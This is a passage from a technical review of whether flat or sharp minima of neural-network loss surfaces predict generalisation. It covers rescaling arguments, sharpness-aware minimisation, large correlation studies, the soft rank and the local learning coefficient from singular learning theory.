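| Fully connected, MNIST digits | 98.0%, 97.8% | 1.2, 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT speech | 64.0%, 59.5% | 1.4, 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.0%, 77.3% | 29, 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.2%, 87.3% | 8.7, 925 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.6%, 46.5% | 30, 259 |
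| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.1%, 57.8% | 13, 422 |

Large batches gave sharper minima and lower test accuracy every time. Keskar and colleagues suggested that the noise in small-batch gradients pushes the weights out of narrow basins. But a larger rise in sharpness did not always come with a larger drop in accuracy. On MNIST, sharpness rose about 170-fold and accuracy fell by 0.2 points, while for the shallow CIFAR-100 network sharpness rose ninefold and accuracy fell by three points.

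Batch size also changes the number of updates. One pass through CIFAR-10 takes about 195 updates with batches of 256 and ten with batches of 5,000. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) made this point in reply. A survey, *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), reports that researchers removed the gap by adapting the number of updates. Others trained on ImageNet with batches of up to 8,192 images without losing accuracy, by raising the learning rate in proportion to the batch size and warming it up. Large batches therefore do not have to generalise worse, which weakens the case that sharpness caused the original gap.

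### One function, two sharpnesses

The minima (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) of the two-weight network have sharpness 2 and about 100, but they compute the same function and so have the same error on any test set. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that ReLU networks also have minima that differ in sharpness but compute the same function. Multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number α and dividing the next layer's by α leaves the function unchanged, but it divides the curvature within the first layer by α² and multiplies the curvature within the second by α². They proved that, in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, this rescaling can make any minimum with a non-zero Hessian arbitrarily sharp.

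The example also shows where the argument about shifted surfaces fails. Suppose the test target at x = 1 is 1.1 instead of 1, which puts the bottom of the test valley at ab = 1.1. Its nearest point is about 0.07 away from (1, 1) but only 0.01 away from (10, 0.1). The test loss is 0.005 at both minima, because the smaller shift at the sharper minimum offsets its greater curvature.

Measuring flatness by volume does not help. In the two-weight network, the weights with loss below ε form a strip around the curve ab = 1. At each a, the strip is 2√(2ε)/a wide in the b direction, so its area between a = 1 and a = A grows without limit, in proportion to log A. Dinh and colleagues proved more generally that the low-loss region around such a minimum has infinite volume, so by this measure all such minima are equally flat.

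These constructions refute the claim that good generalisation requires a small Hessian, but they do not show that training finds the sharp versions. With a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent cannot settle at (10, 0.1) because the loss is too sharp there. Weight decay also favours (1, 1), where the sum of the squared weights is 2, over (10, 0.1), where it is 100.01. Flatness could therefore still correlate with test error among the networks that training produces.

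### Measures that ignore rescaling

Jungmin Kwon and colleagues proposed adaptive sharpness in 2021. It perturbs each weight in proportion to its size. For small perturbations around a minimum, the worst-case version depends on the largest eigenvalue of a rescaled Hessian, in which the entry for weights i and j is multiplied by |wᵢ||wⱼ|. Every entry of this matrix is 1 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), so its eigenvalues are 0 and 2 at both points.

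Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, show that adaptive sharpness is unaffected by the main rescalings in residual networks and vision transformers, but still depends on the scale of a classifier's logits. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, multiplying its logits by a constant above 1 lowers both the loss and the sharpness without changing any classification. They therefore also tested a version that divides the logits for each example by their standard deviation.

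Even a sharpness measure that depends only on the function the network computes has to suit the data. Andriushchenko and colleagues analysed linear models whose coefficients are products of two weights, βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ. With a suitable rescaling, average-case adaptive sharpness equals the sum of the |βᵢ|, and worst-case adaptive sharpness equals the largest |βᵢ|. For the coefficients (2, 0, 0, 0), both measures equal 2, but for (1, 1, 1, 1) the average-case measure is 4 and the worst-case measure is 1. The average-case measure therefore favours solutions with few non-zero coefficients, and the worst-case measure favours evenly spread ones. Which kind generalises better depends on whether the true coefficients are sparse. On a sparse task, the average-case measure had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with test loss across 200 trained models.

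### Large comparisons

According to *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021), Yiding Jiang and colleagues tested more than 40 complexity measures in 2019 and found that sharpness measures predicted generalisation best. They used convolutional networks on small image datasets. Andriushchenko and colleagues repeated the comparison on larger and more varied networks. They used Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.3 between sharpness and test error means the sharper network of a pair had the higher error 65% of the time.

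| Networks | What varied | Correlation of sharpness with test error |
|---|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet | augmentation, weight decay, dropout | near zero or negative |
| 72 versions of the image-text model CLIP, 71 of them fine-tuned on ImageNet | learning rate, training length, augmentation and others | no useful prediction on ImageNet, negative on altered images |
| 50 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another | random seed | at most 0.04 |
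| 200 ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 | learning rate, augmentation, optimiser settings | 0.30 or −0.36, depending on the version |
| 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 | the same | down to −0.68 |

For the BERT models, the correlation stayed near zero even on a test set where error rates ranged from 45% to 95%. The CIFAR-10 comparison included only networks with at most 1% training error, so training that stopped far from a minimum cannot explain the weak results.

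Sharpness correlated strongly with test error within groups of ResNets trained with the same augmentation. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that adaptive sharpness mostly tracked the learning rate, with higher rates giving flatter networks. High learning rates tend to help when a ResNet trains from scratch, but during fine-tuning they can damage the features a pretrained model has learned, so the flatter fine-tuned networks did worse on altered images.

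Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2022), in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, changed one part of training at a time. They trained a VGG-11 network on CIFAR-10 to 99% training accuracy and measured the largest Hessian eigenvalue without rescaling.

| Change to training | Largest eigenvalue | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Higher learning rate, batches of 100 | falls | rises |
| Higher learning rate, batches of 5,000 | falls | levels off |
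| Learning rate and batch size raised in proportion, small batches | falls | unchanged |
| Very strong dropout | falls | falls |
| Batch normalisation, large batches and high learning rates | no consistent fall | rises |

With large batches, the top eigenvalue was near the stability limit, 2/η, so it mainly reflected the learning rate η that Kaur and colleagues had chosen. Some small-batch and large-batch runs also had similar eigenvalues but clearly different test accuracy. *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning* (2017) had earlier found that regularised DenseNets tended to have larger top eigenvalues than unregularised ones and still generalised better.

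### Training for flatness

If flatness improves generalisation, an optimiser designed to find flat minima should produce networks that generalise better. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (Foret et al., 2020) introduced such a method, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which aims to lower the highest loss within a distance ρ of the current weights. At each step, SAM computes the gradient, moves the weights a distance ρ uphill, computes the gradient there, and uses that second gradient to update the original weights. When the current weights are at a minimum, the highest loss within distance ρ is approximately the loss at the minimum plus ½ρ² times the sharpness.

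SAM often improves test accuracy, but this does not prove that flatness is the reason. When Kaur and colleagues applied SAM more strongly, the largest Hessian eigenvalue fell at every batch size, but test accuracy rose only with small batches and sometimes dropped with large ones.

In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) proved that a small change to a network's architecture can determine whether all the flattest networks that fit the training data generalise. They measured sharpness by the trace of the Hessian and studied two-layer ReLU networks. An input was a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1, and its label was the product of the first two. When the hidden units have no biases (constants added to their inputs), all the flattest networks generalise well, but when they have biases, some of the flattest networks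 are wrong on every input outside the training set.

At a perfect fit, the Hessian's trace is proportional to the average squared length of the output's gradient over the training examples. An active hidden unit with activation h and output weight v contributes h² + v²(d + 1) to this squared length, which is at least 2√(d + 1)·|vh|. The active units' products vh must add up to the label, +1 or −1, so the squared length is at least 2√(d + 1) on every example. A network that fits perfectly reaches this lower bound if exactly one unit, suitably scaled, is active on each example.

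Two very different networks do so, with exactly the same Hessian trace. One has four hidden units, one for each combination of the first two input coordinates, and is right on every possible input. The other has one hidden unit for each training example, which only that example activates, so it outputs zero on all other inputs. With d = 30 and 100 training examples, this second network is right on 100 inputs out of about a billion.

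Wen and colleagues then trained networks with SAM on batches of one example.

| Network | Do all the flattest networks generalise? | Does SAM find one that generalises? |
|---|---|---|
| No biases | yes | yes |
| Biases | no | no |
| Simplified batch normalisation | yes, given a suitable training set | yes |
| Simplified layer normalisation | no | yes |

In the last row, SAM found a network that generalises well even though there were equally flat ones that generalise badly, so something other than low sharpness must have led to this result. These are toy networks and one artificial task, but one counterexample rules out a general theorem. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) finds a similar problem with published bounds on test error, because networks that fit the training data but generalise badly can be rescaled to be as flat as the bounds require.

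### Counting the stiff directions

Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, argue that flatness does matter and that researchers have summarised the Hessian badly. They propose the soft rank,

Σ λᵢ / (λᵢ + κ)

where κ is the strength of weight decay. An eigenvalue far above κ counts as almost 1, and one far below κ counts as almost 0. The soft rank therefore estimates how many directions the data determine, and hardly depends on how steep the steepest ones are. With κ = 0.01, it is 0.995 at (1, 1) in the two-weight network and 0.9999 at (10, 0.1).

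Classical statistics suggests why the soft rank should predict the gap between training and test loss. Suppose a network's predicted probabilities match the true frequencies, and its errors and confidence are uncorrelated with the derivatives of its outputs. Then, for a large number n of training examples, the expected gap is approximately the soft rank divided by n. A soft rank of 5,000 with 50,000 examples gives a gap of about 0.1.

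Shoham and colleagues tested whether flatter minima generalise better using three small architectures and three image datasets, with 5,000 to 20,000 training examples and a range of training settings. They used the Fisher matrix in place of the Hessian. The rank correlation with the generalisation gap was 0.84 for the soft rank, 0.28 for the trace and 0.08 for the largest eigenvalue.

The figure of 0.84 is compatible with the near-zero correlations of Andriushchenko and colleagues, who compared networks trained on the same examples and asked which had the lowest test error. Shoham and colleagues pooled different datasets and training-set sizes, which change the gap a great deal and may be easier to rank. The prediction also became worse as the networks overfitted. An uncalibrated network needs a correction factor, the ratio of its errors to its uncertainty. With overfitting, this factor shrinks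 towards zero on training data but can become very large on test data, so it cannot be estimated from the training set alone.

### Sharper networks that test better

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, reached the opposite result with measures designed to be unaffected by rescaling. One was relative flatness, introduced by Henning Petzka and colleagues in 2021, which combines the curvature and weight size of the last layer. A larger value means a sharper minimum. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained ten networks with each training method, using the same ten sets of starting weights for every method. The table gives averages for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

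| Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Relative flatness (higher is sharper) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100% | 72.0% | 35 |
| SAM | 100% | 79.4% | 75 |
| Augmented images | 99% | 88.6% | 2,903 |
| Augmented images and SAM | 98% | 90.8% | 4,971 |

The best networks were the sharpest, and SAM on its own made the minimum sharper. Sharpness may therefore reflect how complex the learned function is. In a smaller experiment, networks trained to separate two concentric circles of points were sharper when the circles were closer together, although all of them classified every test point correctly.

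The networks' confidence in their predictions is another likely reason for the difference in the table. Taleghani, Mohammadi and Marchetti (2026), in *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models*, derive the trace of the Hessian for the last layer of a classifier. For a single example, the trace is the squared length of the features entering that layer times 1 − Σp², where the p's are the predicted probabilities. With two classes, the second factor is 0.18 for a prediction that is 90% certain and 0.02 for one that is 99% certain. A more confident network therefore looks flatter even if its features are the same.

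The baseline network in the table was badly overconfident. Its confidence differed from its accuracy by about 19 percentage points on average, compared with 1.4 points for the network trained with both augmentation and SAM. The baseline was probably flat partly because it fitted the training images too confidently. The experiment shows that networks trained in different ways cannot be ranked by flatness, but it does not show that sharpness itself helps.

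### Is flatness necessary?

Han and colleagues (2025) looked for a causal link between flatness and generalisation in grokking, where a network memorises its training data and only much later starts to generalise. Taleghani and colleagues recount that the study tested two candidates, relative flatness and neural collapse, in which the features of each class shrink towards a single point. Only relative flatness consistently predicted when generalisation began. Steering training away from flat solutions delayed generalisation, but interfering with neural collapse did not. On this evidence, flatness may be necessary for generalisation even if it is not sufficient.

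The training penalty in that experiment used a simplified formula for relative flatness. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, showed that this formula can give different values for networks that compute the same function, because it contains the squared length of the last layer's weights. Adding the same vector to every class's weights leaves all the predictions unchanged but can change that length. For two classes with one feature, the weights (1, −1) and (101, 99) give identical predictions, but the formula is 10,001 times larger for the second pair. The penalty can therefore push two networks that make identical predictions in different directions.

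Subtracting the average weight vector from every class removes the ambiguity. In 45 paired tests on single training steps, the corrected penalty had the same effect on equivalent networks, while the original penalty did not. In long runs on CIFAR-10, Opazo found that generalisation could be strongly suppressed and later recovered, but evidence of a delay specifically after memorisation was less consistent. Interfering with flatness can evidently harm generalisation, but it remains open whether the loss of flatness causes the harm.

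Opazo also found an error in an argument that uses the same formula to guarantee that small changes to an input cannot raise the loss much. Suppose three training examples all have the input x = 1, and two are labelled 1 while the third is labelled 0. At the minimum, their gradients cancel, but none is zero. Moving the input to 0.99 raises the loss on an example labelled 1 by 0.0023, over 210 times the amount the formula allows. Because the gradients on individual examples can be nonzero at a minimum, curvature alone cannot guarantee that the loss will rise only slightly.

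### What zero eigenvalues hide

The largest eigenvalue, the trace and the soft rank depend only on second derivatives. They are therefore the same for the losses x² and x² + y⁴ at the origin, where both Hessians have eigenvalues 2 and 0. But x² + y⁴ increases along y in both directions from the origin, while x² stays constant. The area where the loss is below ε, measured inside the box where x and y lie between −1 and 1, differs between the two. Without the box, this area would be infinite for x².

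| Loss | Eigenvalues at the origin | Area with loss below ε | Area for ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 2 and 0 | 4ε^(1/2) | 0.04 |
| x² + y⁴ | 2 and 0 | 3.5ε^(3/4) | 0.0035 |
| x² + y² | 2 and 2 | πε | 0.0003 |

The exponents come from the width of the region in each direction. Along x, the loss stays below ε up to a distance of ε^(1/2). Along y, that distance is ε^(1/4) if the loss is quartic, and the full width of the box, whatever ε is, if the loss is exactly flat.

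The Hessian at a minimum gives only a range for the exponent. Each non-zero eigenvalue adds ½. Along the remaining directions, the lowest-order term of a smooth loss cannot be cubic, because the loss would then fall on one side of the minimum. The lowest possible term is quartic, so each of these directions adds between 0 and ¼. For a network with ten million weights and a Hessian in which 1% of the eigenvalues are non-zero, the exponent could be anywhere between 50,000 and about 2.5 million.

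### The local learning coefficient

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory studies statistical models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. Classical statistics usually assumes a single best setting with positive curvature in every direction, but neural networks violate that assumption. In Watanabe's theory, the volume of settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks like ε^q, sometimes with a logarithmic factor. The exponent q is the learning coefficient. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) explains that q is d/2 if the data determine all d weights. Each direction the data leave free lowers q.

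*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) extends the definition to a single local minimum by measuring the volume only in a ball around it. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) notes that the local coefficient does not change under smooth, invertible changes of coordinates. Rescaling the weights is such a change, so the coefficient is ½ at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1).

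The link to generalisation comes from Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian learner gives each setting of the weights a probability that falls exponentially with n times its loss, where n is the number of examples. Settings with a loss more than about 1/n above the minimum therefore contribute little, and the total probability of a solution shrinks like n^(−q). With n = 10,000, a solution shaped like x² is about ten times as probable as one shaped like x² + y⁴. *Patterning* (2026) describes the coefficient q as a measure of complexity that determines which of several equal-loss solutions a Bayesian learner favours. Watanabe showed that when a Bayesian learner can represent the truth, its expected test loss exceeds the best possible by about q/n. Gradient descent does not sample from this distribution, so these results apply to trained networks only by analogy.

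### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can measure a volume in millions of dimensions directly. Lau and colleagues instead let the weights wander near the trained setting w* and record how much the loss rises. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) gives the version for transformers:

estimate of q = nβ · [average of L(w) − L(w*)]

The weights w follow a distribution proportional to exp(−nβL(w) − ½γ|w − w*|²), where β controls how strongly the loss confines them and γ controls how strongly they are pulled back towards w*. Researchers sample from this distribution by running gradient descent with small batches and added random noise.

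In a direction with curvature λ and no pull, the average rise in loss is 1/(2nβ), so the direction contributes ½ to the estimate whatever the value of λ. A quartic direction contributes ¼, and an exactly flat one contributes nothing, which matches the exponents in the table above. If the pull is included and the loss is exactly quadratic, the contribution is

½ · λ / (λ + γ/nβ)

and the total is half the soft rank, with γ/nβ in place of the weight decay κ. The measure that predicted generalisation gaps best for Shoham and colleagues is therefore, on a quadratic surface, twice the estimated learning coefficient.

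Researchers can find out what the new coefficient adds to the Fisher matrix only by computing both. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* argues that, near a trained network, any estimate of such a coefficient is a function of the Fisher matrix plus corrections. A term like y⁴ would appear in the corrections, but a strong pull keeps the weights too close to w* for that term to affect the estimate.

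The estimates also need care, as *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking* (2025) reports that the sampling needed tuning to be numerically stable. Exact values are available only for some small models. Because an earlier formula can differ greatly from known values, *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives upper bounds at points where that formula does not directly apply.

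Lau and colleagues applied the estimator to linear networks with up to 100 million weights, and to image and language models. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) tracked the coefficient during the training of transformers in two settings, alongside changes in their internal structure and behaviour. It reports preliminary evidence that the loss geometry and the stages of development are linked. Later work used a refined version of the coefficient to track how attention heads specialise. These studies examine how one network changes during training, not whether the coefficient ranks finished networks by test error.

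### When curvature predicts test error

Curvature predicts test error best among networks that share an architecture, dataset and augmentation method, train from scratch with small batches, and fit the training data. Differences in sharpness among these networks come mainly from the learning rate and gradient noise, which also affect generalisation. The correlation weakens with large batches, and it can reverse when networks start from a pretrained model or train with different regularisation.

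The test loss is the training loss plus the generalisation gap, and curvature is related at most to the gap. Data augmentation can raise the training loss while shrinking the gap, so a comparison of minima needs to report both. It also needs to use a curvature measure that does not change when the weights are rescaled, and to check calibration, because overconfidence flattens the loss surface. Among summaries of the Hessian, the number of directions whose curvature exceeds the weight decay has the best theoretical support, but it has passed its main test only on small image classifiers.

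Yang and colleagues found that networks with nearly the same Hessian eigenvalues were less accurate when barriers in the loss separated them, so connectivity adds information that the Hessian lacks.
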